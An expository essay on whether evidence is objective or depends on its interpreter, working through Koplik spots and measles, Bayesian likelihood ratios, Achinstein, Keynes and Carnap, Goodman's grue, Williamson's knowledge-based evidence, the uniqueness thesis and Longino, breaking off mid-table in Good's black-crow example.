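# Peer disagreement and the objectivity of evidence: does evidence depend on who interprets it?

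## What evidence is, and what people can disagree about

Evidence is what people rely on when they cannot settle a question just by looking. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, think of it as whatever makes a belief more or less reasonable, and philosophers of science as whatever counts for or against a theory.

People with the same facts often disagree about what those facts show. Well-informed historians disagree about how much a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union influenced Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan, though Kelly (2006) points out in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that there is presumably a fact of the matter. Sometimes the disagreement is wider, and one person thinks a fact supports a conclusion while another thinks it is irrelevant. Such cases raise the question of whether a fact is evidence for a conclusion regardless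 of whether anyone takes it that way, or is evidence only for a particular person, given what they already believe or how they reason.

### The things people call evidence

Forensic experts and archaeologists use "evidence" to mean physical objects, such as a bloodied knife or something dug out of the ground. Philosophers have mostly meant something else, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), also by Kelly, collects their proposals. Bertrand Russell thought of evidence as sense data, the items present in a person's consciousness, and W. V. Quine thought of it as the stimulation of the sensory receptors. More recently, Timothy Williamson has identified a person's evidence with all the propositions that person knows, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman have identified it with the person's current mental states.

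Williamson takes evidence to be propositions (things that are true or false, such as that the knife is bloody) because of how people use evidence when they reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* sets out the argument. Hypotheses explain evidence, but nobody can explain a knife, only why the knife is bloody. Evidence can be probable or improbable, and a knife is neither. Evidence can also rule out a hypothesis by contradicting it, which only something true or false can do. For example, if I was in Cleveland, I can't have committed a murder in Columbus at the same time.

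The usual reply is that some beliefs seem to rest on no further proposition. If every belief needed another justified belief to support it, the chain would never end, and a person's belief that her back hurts seems to rest on the pain itself. So experiences may have to count as evidence too. Williamson can answer that an experience provides a person with evidence without being evidence, and the matter remains open.

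What evidence is matters to disagreement mainly because it affects whether two people can ever have the same evidence. Two doctors can share what they both observe, such as the inside of a patient's mouth, but not a private experience such as a headache. The question of what a fact shows arises on all of these accounts, so it does little harm to speak of states of affairs. These are ways the world is, such as a child's having spots, before anyone says what they show.

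### Koplik spots

The spots are tiny bluish-white specks on a red background that appear inside the cheek, near the molars, a few days before the measles rash. Kelly's entry puts them on the skin, but this doesn't affect the philosophical point. Henry Koplik, a New York physician, described them in 1896, although *Filatows or Koplik's Spots* (1900), a report in a medical weekly, credits Filatow with the first description.

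Doctors discovered that the spots are a sign of measles, but presumably the spots were a sign of measles long before that. Kelly calls this indicator evidence, meaning that one state of affairs is a reliable sign of another, whether or not anyone knows it.

Now take someone who, through no fault of her own, has never heard of the connection, and who learns that a child has the spots. Does she have evidence that the child has measles? In the indicator sense she does. But she is not being unreasonable if her opinion stays where it was. She would be unreasonable if she *did* become more confident, since as far as she knows the spots have nothing to do with measles. What she lacks is normative evidence, something that gives a particular person a reason to believe a hypothesis. H. P. Grice had the same contrast in view when he offered this sentence in a paper on meaning: Grice (1957), in *Meaning*,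 "Those spots didn't mean anything to me, but to the doctor they meant measles." (Grice's "meant" is stricter than "indicated". On his account spots cannot have meant measles in a child who turns out not to have it, whereas a reliable sign can mislead now and then.)

Some philosophers conclude that normative evidence is a relation between three things. On their view, the spots are evidence of measles *relative to* a set of background beliefs about how things are connected. The doctor's set includes a link between spots and measles that the other woman's lacks.

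Nearly everyone can accept that normative evidence, unlike indicator evidence, depends on people, because the doctor knows more than the other woman, and telling her about the link would end the difference between them. This distinction does not settle the hard cases, where the difference persists even though nobody is missing any information.

### Evidence in numbers

Belief comes in degrees. A person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it, in the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, and the credence she has before taking in a given piece of evidence is her prior. Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the credence before with the credence after. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Write H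 for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. Then:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a doctor's prior that a feverish child has measles is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and, for illustration, that the spots appear in 60% of children with measles and 2% of the others. If she finds the spots, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.02 = 30. Multiplying 1/9 by 30 gives odds of 10 to 3, or a credence of about 0.77. If she finds no spots, the ratio is 0.4/0.98, or about 0.41, and her credence falls to about 0.04.

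The woman who knows of no link between spots and measles considers spots equally likely with or without measles. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her probability for measles stays at 0.1.

Much of the philosophical dispute concerns how these two ratios are related. The 30 compares how often spots accompany measles with how often they accompany other illnesses, while the 1 describes one person's expectations. Bayes's rule works with either. Subjective Bayesians, who place almost no limits on priors beyond consistency, always interpret the rule in terms of personal expectations. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), "E is evidence for H" always implicitly refers to somebody's degrees of belief.

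The rule also shows how people can agree completely about a piece of evidence and still disagree about the conclusion, because they began with different probabilities. A doctor in the middle of a measles outbreak might start with a probability of 0.5 for measles, and a doctor in a country that has eliminated the disease might start with 0.001. Both see the spots and multiply their odds by 30. The first ends at about 0.97 and the second at about 0.03.

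### Facts, relevance and weight

When people do quarrel about the evidence, they may be disagreeing about any of three things.

They may disagree about what the facts are: whether this child has Koplik spots at all, or just some specks of milk.

They may agree on the spots but disagree about relevance, that is, whether the spots count for or against measles. In the terms above, a fact is relevant if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. Someone who puts the ratio at 1 may well say that there is "no evidence" of measles, though people also use that phrase in other ways. Peter Achinstein objects that this is too weak a standard. He argues that the news that Mark Spitz, the Olympic champion, has gone swimming raises the probability that Spitz has drowned, but is hardly evidence that he has. Anyone persuaded by this example will require evidence to do more than slightly change a probability, and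 will then disagree with a Bayesian about relevance even if they agree on every probability.

Or they may disagree about weight, which is how far the ratio is from 1. The ratio of 30 was invented, but the history of the spots provides a real example. According to *Koplik's Sign in Measles*, a report of 1899, Koplik held with "absolute confidence" that the sign appears only in measles, and in 52 consecutive cases at his clinic the diagnosis was never wrong. If the sign does appear only in measles, the ratio has no upper limit. Others doubted the sign, but a hospital doctor named Falkener, who had examined at least 2,000 mouths on wards full of feverish patients, reported never having seen the spots without measles.

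Laboratory tests later gave a very different figure. Kimura, Shirabe and colleagues (2019), in *The Association Between Documentation of Koplik Spots and Laboratory Diagnosis of Measles*, went through 3,023 suspected cases in Japan in which laboratories had looked for the virus's genetic material. Doctors had recorded spots in 48% of the patients with measles and in about 20% of the rest, including 125 patients with rubella. A London study by Zenner and colleagues came out somewhat higher, as *An evaluation of the clinical features of measles virus infection for diagnosis* reports, while that paper's own patients bore Koplik out: every one with spots had measles. With a prior of 0.1 each time, the differences matter a good deal:

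| Estimate | Spots if measles | Spots if not | Ratio | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koplik's claim | 100% | 0% | no limit | 1 |
| Illustration above | 60% | 2% | 30 | 0.77 |
| Zenner and colleagues | 62.5% | 13.9% | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Kimura and colleagues | 48% | 19.8% | 2.4 | 0.21 |

The spots are relevant even at the lowest of these figures, because about 14% of all the Japanese patients had measles, compared with 28% of those with spots.

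Some of the spread probably isn't disagreement. Every patient in the Japanese study had a fever and a rash, so the study compared measles with illnesses that look like it. The spots would presumably be stronger evidence of measles if the comparison were with children in general. So even the indicator relation depends on the population, which is different from depending on someone's opinion.

What looks like a dispute about weight can also turn out to be a dispute about the facts. Koplik maintained that patients with a measles-like rash but no spots really had rötheln, the old name for rubella. If he was right, every true case of measles has the spots, and their absence rules measles out. Williams (1900), in *Note on a Pre-Exanthematous Sign of Measles*, was convinced that the spots always indicate measles but had diagnosed measles in patients without them, and would not reclassify those patients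 to suit the theory. The two men differed about how much an absence of spots counts because they differed about which children had measles. A modern defender of Koplik has a similar move available. Kimura and colleagues could not obtain photographs, so it is possible that some of what doctors recorded in the rubella patients was not Koplik's spots in the first place. (I would not put much weight on that for 125 patients, but the study cannot exclude it.)

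### Total evidence and epistemic peers

What a person should believe depends on her total evidence, meaning everything she has that bears on the question. A child's spots are evidence of measles, for example, but a further fact can cancel their effect in two ways. It can count directly against measles, as a negative test for the virus does, or it can weaken the link between the spots and measles, as news of rubella at the child's school does by giving the spots another possible source. Two people who seem to disagree about the spots may therefore be responding to different total evidence.

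To find out whether evidence itself leaves room for disagreement, philosophers try to remove differences of that kind. They do this by considering epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence on a question and are about equally reliable in judging it. Kelly requires peers to be equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He borrowed the term from Gutting, who in 1982 had used it for equality in the virtues alone. The woman who has never heard of Koplik is not the doctor's peer on measles, however clever she is. Two doctors who have examined the same child and read the same studies might be peers, even if one uses a ratio of 30 and the other 2.4.

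The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a looser kind of peer, someone just as likely to get the answer right, whose weakness in one respect may be offset by a strength in another. But a person can consider someone equally likely to be right overall without considering them equally likely to be right if the two disagree. She may think Taylor is as likely as she is to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, and also think that if Taylor denied it, there would be a 95% chance that Taylor was wrong. By contrast, two students, Janice and Danny, know that when their answers to mathematics problems have differed, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong the other 20%. Danny has no such reason to think that Janice is the one who made a mistake.

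Almost no two people are exact peers. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement concedes this and compares peers to people of the same weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but often nobody can tell which is heavier, and for most decisions they can then be treated as equal. Kelly similarly points out that whether two people count as equal in height depends on how finely one measures, and that everyday standards for intelligence or thoughtfulness are loose enough for many people to count as equals.

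If two such peers still read the same evidence differently, there are four main accounts of what is going on:

- Evidence is independent of its interpreters, so that what it supports is the same whoever is looking, and at least one of the two has misjudged it (the uniqueness thesis, on which a body of evidence permits exactly one rational attitude to any proposition, is a strict version).
- Evidence depends on background beliefs, because a state of affairs supports a hypothesis only in the light of beliefs about how things are connected, and the two may differ in those.
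- Evidence depends on epistemic standards, the ways people get from evidence to belief, and rational people may have different ones.
- The data themselves differ with the observer, since what people see, or how they describe it, depends on the theories they hold, and the two never had quite the same evidence to begin with.

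## The view that evidence is independent of anyone's opinion

Someone who denies that the Holocaust happened may be satisfied with his evidence. If he is consistent and closed-minded enough, everything he reads will seem to confirm his view. Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, uses such cases to object to any theory on which evidence depends on how things seem to a person or on what he takes for granted. The relevant evidence is mostly public, and it doesn't support the denier's view, whatever he thinks of it.

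Examples like this make it natural to treat evidence as independent of opinion, but they don't show what makes one thing evidence for another. Philosophers have tried to explain this by connections between things in the world, by logic, or by what people know. Each proposal has to explain why nobody can say how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, if the degree of support doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

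### Achinstein's four concepts

Peter Achinstein thinks people use the word "evidence" for four different things. Newman (2012) retells one of his examples in *Thinking about Achinstein's philosophy of science*. On Monday a patient, Sam, has spots on his belly, and his doctor takes them as evidence of measles. On Friday test results show that Sam instead has a rare virus, which produces the same spots in 1% of cases.

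On Monday the spots were the doctor's *subjective* evidence, which requires only that a person or community believes them to be genuine evidence, so even an incompetent doctor could have had it. The spots were also evidence relative to this doctor's *epistemic situation*, because anyone who knew what he knew on Monday would have been justified in believing that they were genuine evidence.

Achinstein's other two concepts don't mention anyone's beliefs. The spots were *potential* evidence of measles because spots of that kind usually indicate measles, which made them a good reason to believe Sam had measles whether or not anyone realised it. They were never *veridical* evidence, because that would have required Sam to have measles and the spots to have a real connection to it. Achinstein thinks scientists want veridical evidence.

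Potential evidence is the basic notion, and Huang, in a Durham thesis on theories of evidence, sets out the definition. E is potential evidence for H, given background information B, if and only if E and B are true, E does not entail H, and

P(there is an explanatory connection between E and H | E and B) > 1/2

A hypothesis H and evidence E have an explanatory connection if H correctly explains E, if E correctly explains H, or if something else explains both. For example, the hypothesis that smoking causes lung cancer explains why the two are correlated, and Tom's lack of a heartbeat explains the hypothesis that he is dead. If a coin lands heads 100 times in a row, a heavy bias would explain both that run and another head on the next toss.

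The threshold of a half prevents the same evidence from being a good reason to believe two incompatible things. It also means that a champion swimmer's entering the water is not evidence that the swimmer will drown, since drowning is more likely there than at home but still very unlikely. Logins, in *Is an increase in probability always an increase in evidential support?*, concentrates on another of Achinstein's examples. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, John has 100 and Bill has one, and somebody destroys all the other tickets before the draw. Bill's chance of winning rises from 1/1000 to 1/101, and John's rises from 1/10 to 100/101. If anything that made a claim more probable were evidence for it, the destruction of the tickets would be evidence both that Bill won and that John won. Achinstein thinks it is evidence only that John won.

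Bayesians usually reply that "evidence" can mean either whatever raises a probability or whatever makes it high. Logins rejects this reply but suggests, as a compromise, that Achinstein may be right about the ordinary phrase "evidence that Bill won" but hasn't shown that Bill's winning is no better supported after the tickets are gone than before. That seems right, and doctors need the weaker notion, on which evidence only has to raise a probability. Huang describes a man whose abnormal liver test raises the probability of liver cancer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, proportionally about the same rise as in Bill's case. Cancer is still very unlikely, but the test result is a good reason to order a scan.

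The choice of standard matters for Koplik spots. With a prior of 0.1, the spots can pass Achinstein's test if the likelihood ratio is 30, the invented figure. If it is 2.4, as in the Japanese study, measles remains improbable, and Achinstein would have to conclude that the spots are not evidence of measles. In an outbreak, with a prior of 0.5, a ratio of 2.4 would raise the probability to 0.71, and the spots could pass again. Under his test, two doctors who disagreed only about a number would therefore disagree about whether there was any evidence. But this doesn't make evidence a matter of opinion, because on either standard the answer depends on the true probabilities.

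The demand for an explanatory connection needs its own defence. High probability alone is not enough. If nine in ten feverish children don't have measles, a feverish child in a blue coat probably doesn't have measles, but the coat is no evidence of that. However, the coat also doesn't change the probability. A definition that required evidence to raise the probability and bring it above a half would exclude the coat, the swimmer and Bill's ticket without mentioning explanation. Achinstein rejects that definition because he believes evidence sometimes doesn't raise the probability of what it is evidence for. Sherrilyn Roush argues in *Positive Relevance Defended* that two of his examples of this fail, and that without them he has no motive for bringing in explanation.

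More important for the question of objectivity is Achinstein's claim that people usually have to find out by investigation whether one thing is evidence for another. Huang reports his example of a drug trial in which 950 of 1,000 patients got better. It looks like strong evidence for the drug until a companion study finds that 990 of 1,000 patients who did not take it also got better, and faster. It is still true that 950 patients recovered, but their recovery was not good evidence that the drug works. (Achinstein's own hypothesis is that a patient called Hilary will get better after taking the drug. The example works less well for that, since if the symptoms usually clear up by themselves, this would explain both the 950 recoveries and hers.)

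Darrell Rowbottom replies that one can treat the soundness of the first study as a background assumption. Given that assumption, the result logically supports the drug, and the companion study shows only that the assumption was false. Huang finds this interpretation equally convincing. On both accounts, the people who trusted the first study may have been reasonable but wrong about what it showed.

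Critics complain that Achinstein's definition is useless to scientists, who can rarely tell whether they have veridical evidence because they can rarely be sure that the hypothesis is true. According to Newman, Philip Kitcher thinks the definition is like telling scientists to believe the truth without telling them how to recognise it. Achinstein answers that he was defining evidence, not providing a test for it. This is a fair answer if the question is whether evidence depends on anyone's opinion, because things can exist before anyone can test for them, as the link between Koplik spots and measles did.

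It only partly answers the question about degrees of support. Potential evidence requires only a probability above one half, and a rough estimate is often enough to check that. For Koplik spots, researchers can also count cases. But nobody can count cases of Truman deciding to drop the bomb. For events like this, Achinstein's definition relies on an objective probability without explaining how to work it out.

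### Keynes and Carnap on logical support

Perhaps the probability comes from logic. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is certainly mortal, whatever anyone thinks. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) proposed that weaker evidence is logically related to a conclusion in a similar way, but makes it rational to believe the conclusion only to some degree.

Keynes compared probability to distance. A proposition is probable only in relation to some evidence, as a place is three miles away only in relation to some other place. When new evidence makes an opinion untenable, the opinion is still probable in relation to the old evidence, just as a traveller's destination is still three miles from his starting point after he arrives.

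This explains how evidence can be relative to what a person knows without being subjective. The doctor and the woman who has never heard of Koplik spots should differ in their confidence, but the same level of confidence is right for everyone who knows exactly what the woman knows.

Keynes thought that the probability relation between propositions was too basic to define, but that people could perceive it directly. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, replied that he didn't perceive it, and suspected that others didn't either, because they agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions. The simplest cases ought to be the easiest, but nobody can say how probable "this is red" makes "that is blue". People agree that a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but they can't say exactly what evidence this is relative to. To Ramsey it was as if everyone knew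 the laws of geometry but no one could tell whether a given object was round or square. When he wanted to know how probable one proposition made another, he tried to imagine knowing only the first and to guess how confident he would then be in the second.

Ramsey is surely right about red and blue, but it is less clear how much follows from this. People can often see that one set of facts supports a conclusion better than another, even when they can't put a number on either. Keynes accepted that some probabilities have no numerical value. Ramsey thought that a relation people could say so little about would hardly convince a sceptic.

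Calculating the degree of support would be more convincing, and Rudolf Carnap tried to do this in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). To illustrate his method, suppose that three emeralds must each be either green or blue, which allows eight possible sequences. If each sequence had the same initial probability of 1/8, nobody could learn from experience, because after two green emeralds the third would still be as likely to be blue as green.

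Carnap preferred to give the same probability to each possible *number* of green emeralds, and then to divide it equally among the sequences with that number. There are four possible numbers, from none to three, so each gets 1/4. Only one sequence has three greens, and it gets the whole 1/4. Three sequences have two greens and a blue, so green-green-blue gets 1/12. If the first two emeralds are green, the probability that the third is green is therefore

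(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

On this method, anyone who has seen two green emeralds, and knows nothing else relevant, should be 75% confident that the next will be green. This would fully answer Ramsey if logic required people to use the method. But it is hard to see why logic would require equal shares for numbers of green emeralds and forbid them for sequences, and Carnap himself later allowed a continuum of methods. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, defends Carnap's function more modestly, as a precise notion that can serve some of the same purposes as the vague ordinary notion of inductive probability. On this interpretation, some of the precision comes from Carnap rather than from the evidence.

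### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman presented a worse problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as next New Year's Day, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If past cases support the prediction that an emerald first examined after that date will be green, then past cases of exactly the same form support the prediction that it will be grue, which means blue.

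Carnap's method makes the conflict precise. Suppose that people examine two emeralds this year, find that both are green, and will examine a third next year. If they describe the stones as green or blue, the probability that the third is green is 3/4. If they instead describe the stones as grue or not grue, the first two are both grue, and the same calculation gives a probability of 3/4 that the third is grue, and therefore blue. The third emerald can't have both a 3/4 chance of being green and a 3/4 chance of being blue.

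Logical form alone doesn't make "grue" more artificial than "green", even though the definition of "grue" mentions a date. The word has a partner, "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green", which would mean "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise".

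Goodman's example shows that logical form alone cannot determine what evidence supports, but it does not show that opinion determines it. Hardly anyone thinks that people should expect blue emeralds next year, and someone who believes in objective support can look beyond logical form for the reason. John Norton looks to the facts of each subject. In *Why Not Bayes* he argues that any logic of induction assumes something about the world beyond consistency, so it applies only where the facts match its assumptions, and no assumption matches the facts everywhere. For emeralds, the relevant facts would be about what gives the stones their colour, which does not depend on when someone examines them. Norton's approach keeps support objective, but people who disagree about the facts of a subject will also disagree about what the evidence supports.

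### Evidence as what a person knows

Williamson, who also does not try to derive support from logical form, identifies a person's evidence with what that person knows. Since nobody can know something false, all evidence is true, but it can still be misleading. If someone skilfully frames a woman for a crime, the investigators may know where the fingerprints were and what the witnesses said, and these truths make it highly probable that she is guilty.

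Cloos (2009), in *Williamson on Evidence Neutrality*, quotes Williamson's definition of support. A proposition e is evidence for h, for a given person, if and only if e is part of that person's evidence and P(h | e) > P(h). Williamson therefore accepts that any rise in the probability of h is enough, which Achinstein denies.

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson describes the probability P as something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses before any investigation. He denies that it is anyone's credence, even that of an ideally rational person. Suppose p is a logical truth so complicated that nobody has much confidence in it. Then the claim "p is true, and nobody has much confidence in p" may be highly probable on the evidence. But an ideally rational person could not be confident of this claim, because her confidence in p would make it false.

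Williamson has no formula for P, so he too must answer the question about degrees. He compares probability with possibility, which is also vague and can't be defined by the form of sentences. People still need the notion of possibility, and they know some strict rules for it. For example, "A or B" is possible only if A is possible or B is possible. The comparison is a good reply to the objection that objective support must be an illusion if nobody can calculate it, but it doesn't help two historians who have read the same archive and judge the probabilities differently.

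Williamson's account implies that people can be wrong about what their evidence is. A man at the zoo sees a mule painted to look like a zebra. He believes that he knows he saw a zebra, and that this is part of his evidence, but he is wrong about both. Two people can therefore think they share all their evidence when one knows something that the other only seems to know.

Kelly has objected that the account is too hard on victims of an illusion. Suppose a demon makes a woman hallucinate a bloody knife. Her belief that there is blood on the knife is surely better than a belief adopted on a whim. But she doesn't know that there is, and she may never have formed the more cautious thought that there *appears* to be, so on this account she may have no evidence for her belief. Williamson accepts this result. He says what is good about her belief is that she formed it using the same dispositions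 that give people knowledge when no demon interferes. Like Achinstein's doctor, she can be reasonable without having the evidence she thinks she has.

The account may also be too lenient toward people who avoid evidence. Knowledge requires belief, so a denier who dismisses every document has less evidence against his view than an open-minded reader has. Williamson replies that a good cognitive system gathers evidence as well as responding to it. He describes a man choosing between job candidates who pays much more attention to the CVs of people of his preferred race and gender. All the man's resulting beliefs could be knowledge, and his choice could fit his evidence, but he has been negligent in collecting it. Simion (2024), in *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, prefers to change the definition of evidence. On her account, a fact is evidence for a person if she is in a position to know it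 and it raises the probability of the conclusion, even if she ignores it.

### Evidence that people dispute

If a person's evidence is what she knows, then people who disagree about what is true may also disagree about what the evidence is. Williamson therefore rejects what he calls evidence neutrality, the idea that a community of inquirers can always in principle come to know together whether a given proposition is evidence for their inquiry. Weatherson (2009) quotes and examines this idea in *Evidence Neutrality*.

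Williamson thinks the idea, though it sounds fair, gives too much power to anyone who is willing to dispute enough. To find neutral ground with metaphysicians who deny that there are mountains, other people would have to cite as evidence only their own inclination to believe in mountains. It is hard to draw any conclusion about the landscape from facts about what people are inclined to believe. A radical enough sceptic, such as one who doubts reason itself, leaves almost nothing undisputed to argue from.

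A Holocaust denier can use the same tactic. If he calls the documents forgeries, neutrality would seem to require historians to stop using them until he agrees that they are genuine. On Williamson's view, historians who know what happened still know it, and what they know is still evidence, even if it will not persuade the denier.

Cloos objects that this result comes from Williamson's own definition of evidence. If evidence could be false, someone who denies that there are mountains could still agree that "mountains exist" counts as evidence on whether there are mountains in Switzerland. Cloos suggests that inquirers can always agree in principle on relevance, but his own example gives this little support. Two people, Apple and Bill, agree that 40 million Americans have no health insurance. Apple thinks this shows a need for reform, while Bill thinks it doesn't, because he believes that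 many of those people don't want health care. Cloos expects them to make progress by looking at Bill's grounds for that belief. They may make progress this way, but they could just as easily disagree about the grounds.

Weatherson defends a weaker kind of neutrality, on which people can agree about which propositions bear on a question without agreeing about which answer they support. He argues that radical sceptics don't threaten this principle. In Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise, the tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles offers and still won't draw the conclusion. A sceptic can similarly accept the evidence and refuse to reason from it. Weatherson may be right, but people who disagree about what a fact shows usually disagree about which answer it supports, and the weaker principle doesn't guarantee agreement about that.

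A drawback of rejecting neutrality is that the denier can also claim to have good evidence that his critics fail to appreciate. Williamson can say that this claim is false, but he can't promise an argument that the denier would accept.

### The uniqueness thesis

Evidence could be objective and still leave people some freedom in what to conclude from it. The uniqueness thesis, which Richard Feldman and Roger White have defended, rules out that freedom. It holds that only one attitude to any proposition is rational given the same evidence. For Feldman, the possible attitudes are believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement. Stricter versions require one particular credence.

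The uniqueness thesis is stronger than evidentialism, which Kelly's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that two people with exactly the same evidence are exactly alike in what they are justified in believing. Evidentialism allows that both people could be justified in taking either of two attitudes, but the uniqueness thesis rules this out. It also conflicts with subjective Bayesianism, which lets people start with different priors.

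The main reason for the thesis is that a body of evidence, taken as a whole, cannot count both for and against the same claim, though some parts of it may count for the claim and others against it. Feldman imagines a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and who knows that only one of them is guilty. Her evidence as a whole doesn't point to either man over the other, so she should suspend judgement rather than believe whichever she likes.

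Evidence has to be assessed as a whole, because the support that separate pieces give a conclusion can't simply be added up. Williamson illustrates this with a number chosen at random from 1 to 100. A reliable device reports that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. Of these 26 numbers, 25 are odd, so the probability that the number is odd is 25/26. A second report, that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50, would by itself also make the probability 25/26. Either report alone should therefore make a person confident that the number is odd, but the two together entail that it is 50, so a person with both should be certain that it is even.

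If no body of evidence counts both for and against the same claim, then two people who share all their evidence and believe opposite things can't both be right about what it supports. The argument is less persuasive when their opinions are closer. Such evidence might still permit credences of both 0.7 and 0.75, or permit one person to believe cautiously while another suspends judgement. White has further arguments against even this much freedom, involving a pill and a choice of graduate school.

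The question about degrees is also hardest for this thesis, since nobody can say whether a historian's evidence about Truman supports a credence of 0.62 or 0.63. Its defenders can reply that the one rational attitude may be imprecise, such as a range from 0.5 to 0.7. They can also reply that many questions have definite answers that nobody knows, presumably including how much Truman wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union. These replies show that the thesis could be true even though nobody can state the right credence, but they don't show that there is a right credence.

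Whether evidence is independent of anyone's opinion depends on what support is relative to. Keynes thought it was relative only to the evidence. In that case, a body of evidence supports a given conclusion to one degree, just as there is one distance between two towns. Opponents of the objective view think support is also relative to something about the person, such as her background beliefs or standards of reasoning. If they are right, two people could draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake, just as two travellers in different places can correctly give different distances to the same town.

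## The view that evidence depends on background beliefs, and that open criticism makes it objective

A mother sees that her daughter's stomach is covered with red spots and concludes that the girl has measles, because she believes such spots are a symptom of it. If she thought they were a symptom of a stomach complaint, she would make a different diagnosis. If she had grown up thinking of red spots as a sign of good health, she might even be pleased.

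The philosopher of science Helen Longino argues in *Evidence and Hypothesis* (1979) that a state of affairs is evidence for something only in the light of background beliefs about how things are connected. She thinks scientists can still be objective if they state those beliefs openly and let others criticise them.

### Spots, a hat and a gas

Longino writes that states of affairs "do not carry labels" to show what they are evidence for. People take one thing as evidence of another because they believe the two regularly go together. Since people believe in different regularities, they can take the same thing as evidence for different, even conflicting, hypotheses.

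Two people can also draw the same conclusion from the same evidence for different reasons. Suppose a fortune-teller has told the mother that if her daughter has spots on a certain day, the girl will have a disease called measles, but has said nothing about spots and measles usually going together. The mother then relies on a belief that the fortune-teller's predictions tend to come true. Longino concludes that nobody can work out the background belief from the evidence and the conclusion alone.

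Sometimes people use different features of the same thing as evidence. Two men enter a house, see a grey hat on the banister and say that Jones is there. One of them knows nobody else with a hat of that shade. The other knows that Jones always tosses his hat onto the banister in just that way. If the hat had been on the rack, only the first man would have had evidence that Jones was there. If the second man had believed that only Smith tosses hats like that, the two would have disagreed about who was in the house. Longino adds that the weight of evidence, like its relevance, depends on background beliefs. Anyone who thinks the hat's colour is better evidence than its position probably assumes that the shade is harder to reproduce.

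Longino uses the discovery of oxygen to argue that what scientists take as evidence also depends on their background beliefs. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley heated mercury in ordinary air until it formed a powder, then called a calx. When he focused sunlight on the powder, it turned back into mercury and released a gas. Things burned faster and more brightly in this gas than in air, mice became livelier in it, and Priestley felt slightly high when he inhaled it.

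Priestley believed that burning objects give off a substance called phlogiston, which the surrounding air absorbs. He was therefore most interested in how well things burned. He inferred that the gas absorbed phlogiston unusually fast because it had little of its own, so he called it "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier no longer believed in phlogiston and thought that a metal combines with a fixed proportion of the air when it turns into a calx. He was most interested in the fact that the gas came out of the calx. This, together with the gas's unusual properties, suggested to him that it was a new gas and a component of air. He later named it oxygen.

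Priestley and Lavoisier had the same experimental information. Lavoisier at first worked from Priestley's description of the experiment, so the description can't have depended on believing in phlogiston. Longino uses this to argue against Thomas Kuhn, who thought the two men saw different things.

### From "taken as evidence" to "is evidence"

The argument so far is about what people *take* as evidence, and someone who thinks evidence is objective can accept all of it. But Longino also says that whether something *is* evidence depends on background beliefs.

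Longino's argument for this is a regress. Someone might object that only one of two conflicting background beliefs is true, so only one person is right about the evidence. But to find out which belief is true, people need evidence about it. Whatever they find will count as evidence only in light of some further belief, which will need evidence too, and so on. She concludes that nobody can settle the matter "with any finality" by appealing to evidence. Anyone who still distinguishes what is evidence from what people take to be evidence must therefore suppose there is some other way to discover which background beliefs are true. Empiricists recognise no other way apart from immediate perception, so she thinks they have to accept that evidence is relative.

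The regress is a problem for anyone who wants certainty, but it doesn't eliminate the distinction between being evidence and being taken as evidence. That distinction requires only that background beliefs be true or false, not that anyone be able to find out which they are. For example, Koplik spots were a sign of measles before anyone knew it.

Haack (2001), in *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence*, draws a better distinction, between whether evidence is relevant and whether people judge it to be. Two members of a hiring committee notice that a candidate loops his f's. One thinks handwriting reveals character and the other thinks this is nonsense, so they disagree about whether the loops are relevant. Their judgements depend on their background beliefs, but whether the loops are relevant depends on whether handwriting indicates character.

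Longino could answer that a relation nobody can conclusively identify is of little use to people in a dispute. This objection resembles Kitcher's complaint about Achinstein's definition of evidence and can be answered the same way. The objection is a good reason to want a method for testing background beliefs, but it doesn't make evidence relative to them.

### A black crow that counts against black crows

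Even if support always depends on a background, it may not depend on anyone's opinion, as Keynes's comparison with distance suggests. The mother and someone who associates spots with good health can agree that the spots are evidence of measles *given that* such spots are usually a symptom of it. In general, "E supports H given background K" can be true even for people who reject K.

The statistician I. J. Good, replying to a paradox of Carl Hempel's, found an example in which changing the background beliefs reverses what an observation supports. A black crow seems to support the hypothesis that all crows are black. By the same reasoning, a white shoe supports the hypothesis that all non-black things are non-crows. These two hypotheses are logically equivalent, so a white shoe also seems to be evidence that all crows are black.

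Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, denied that a black crow always supports the hypothesis in the first place. Suppose people know that they live in one of two worlds:

| | World 1: all crows are black | World 2: one crow is white |
|---|---|---|
| Black crows | 100 | 1,000 |
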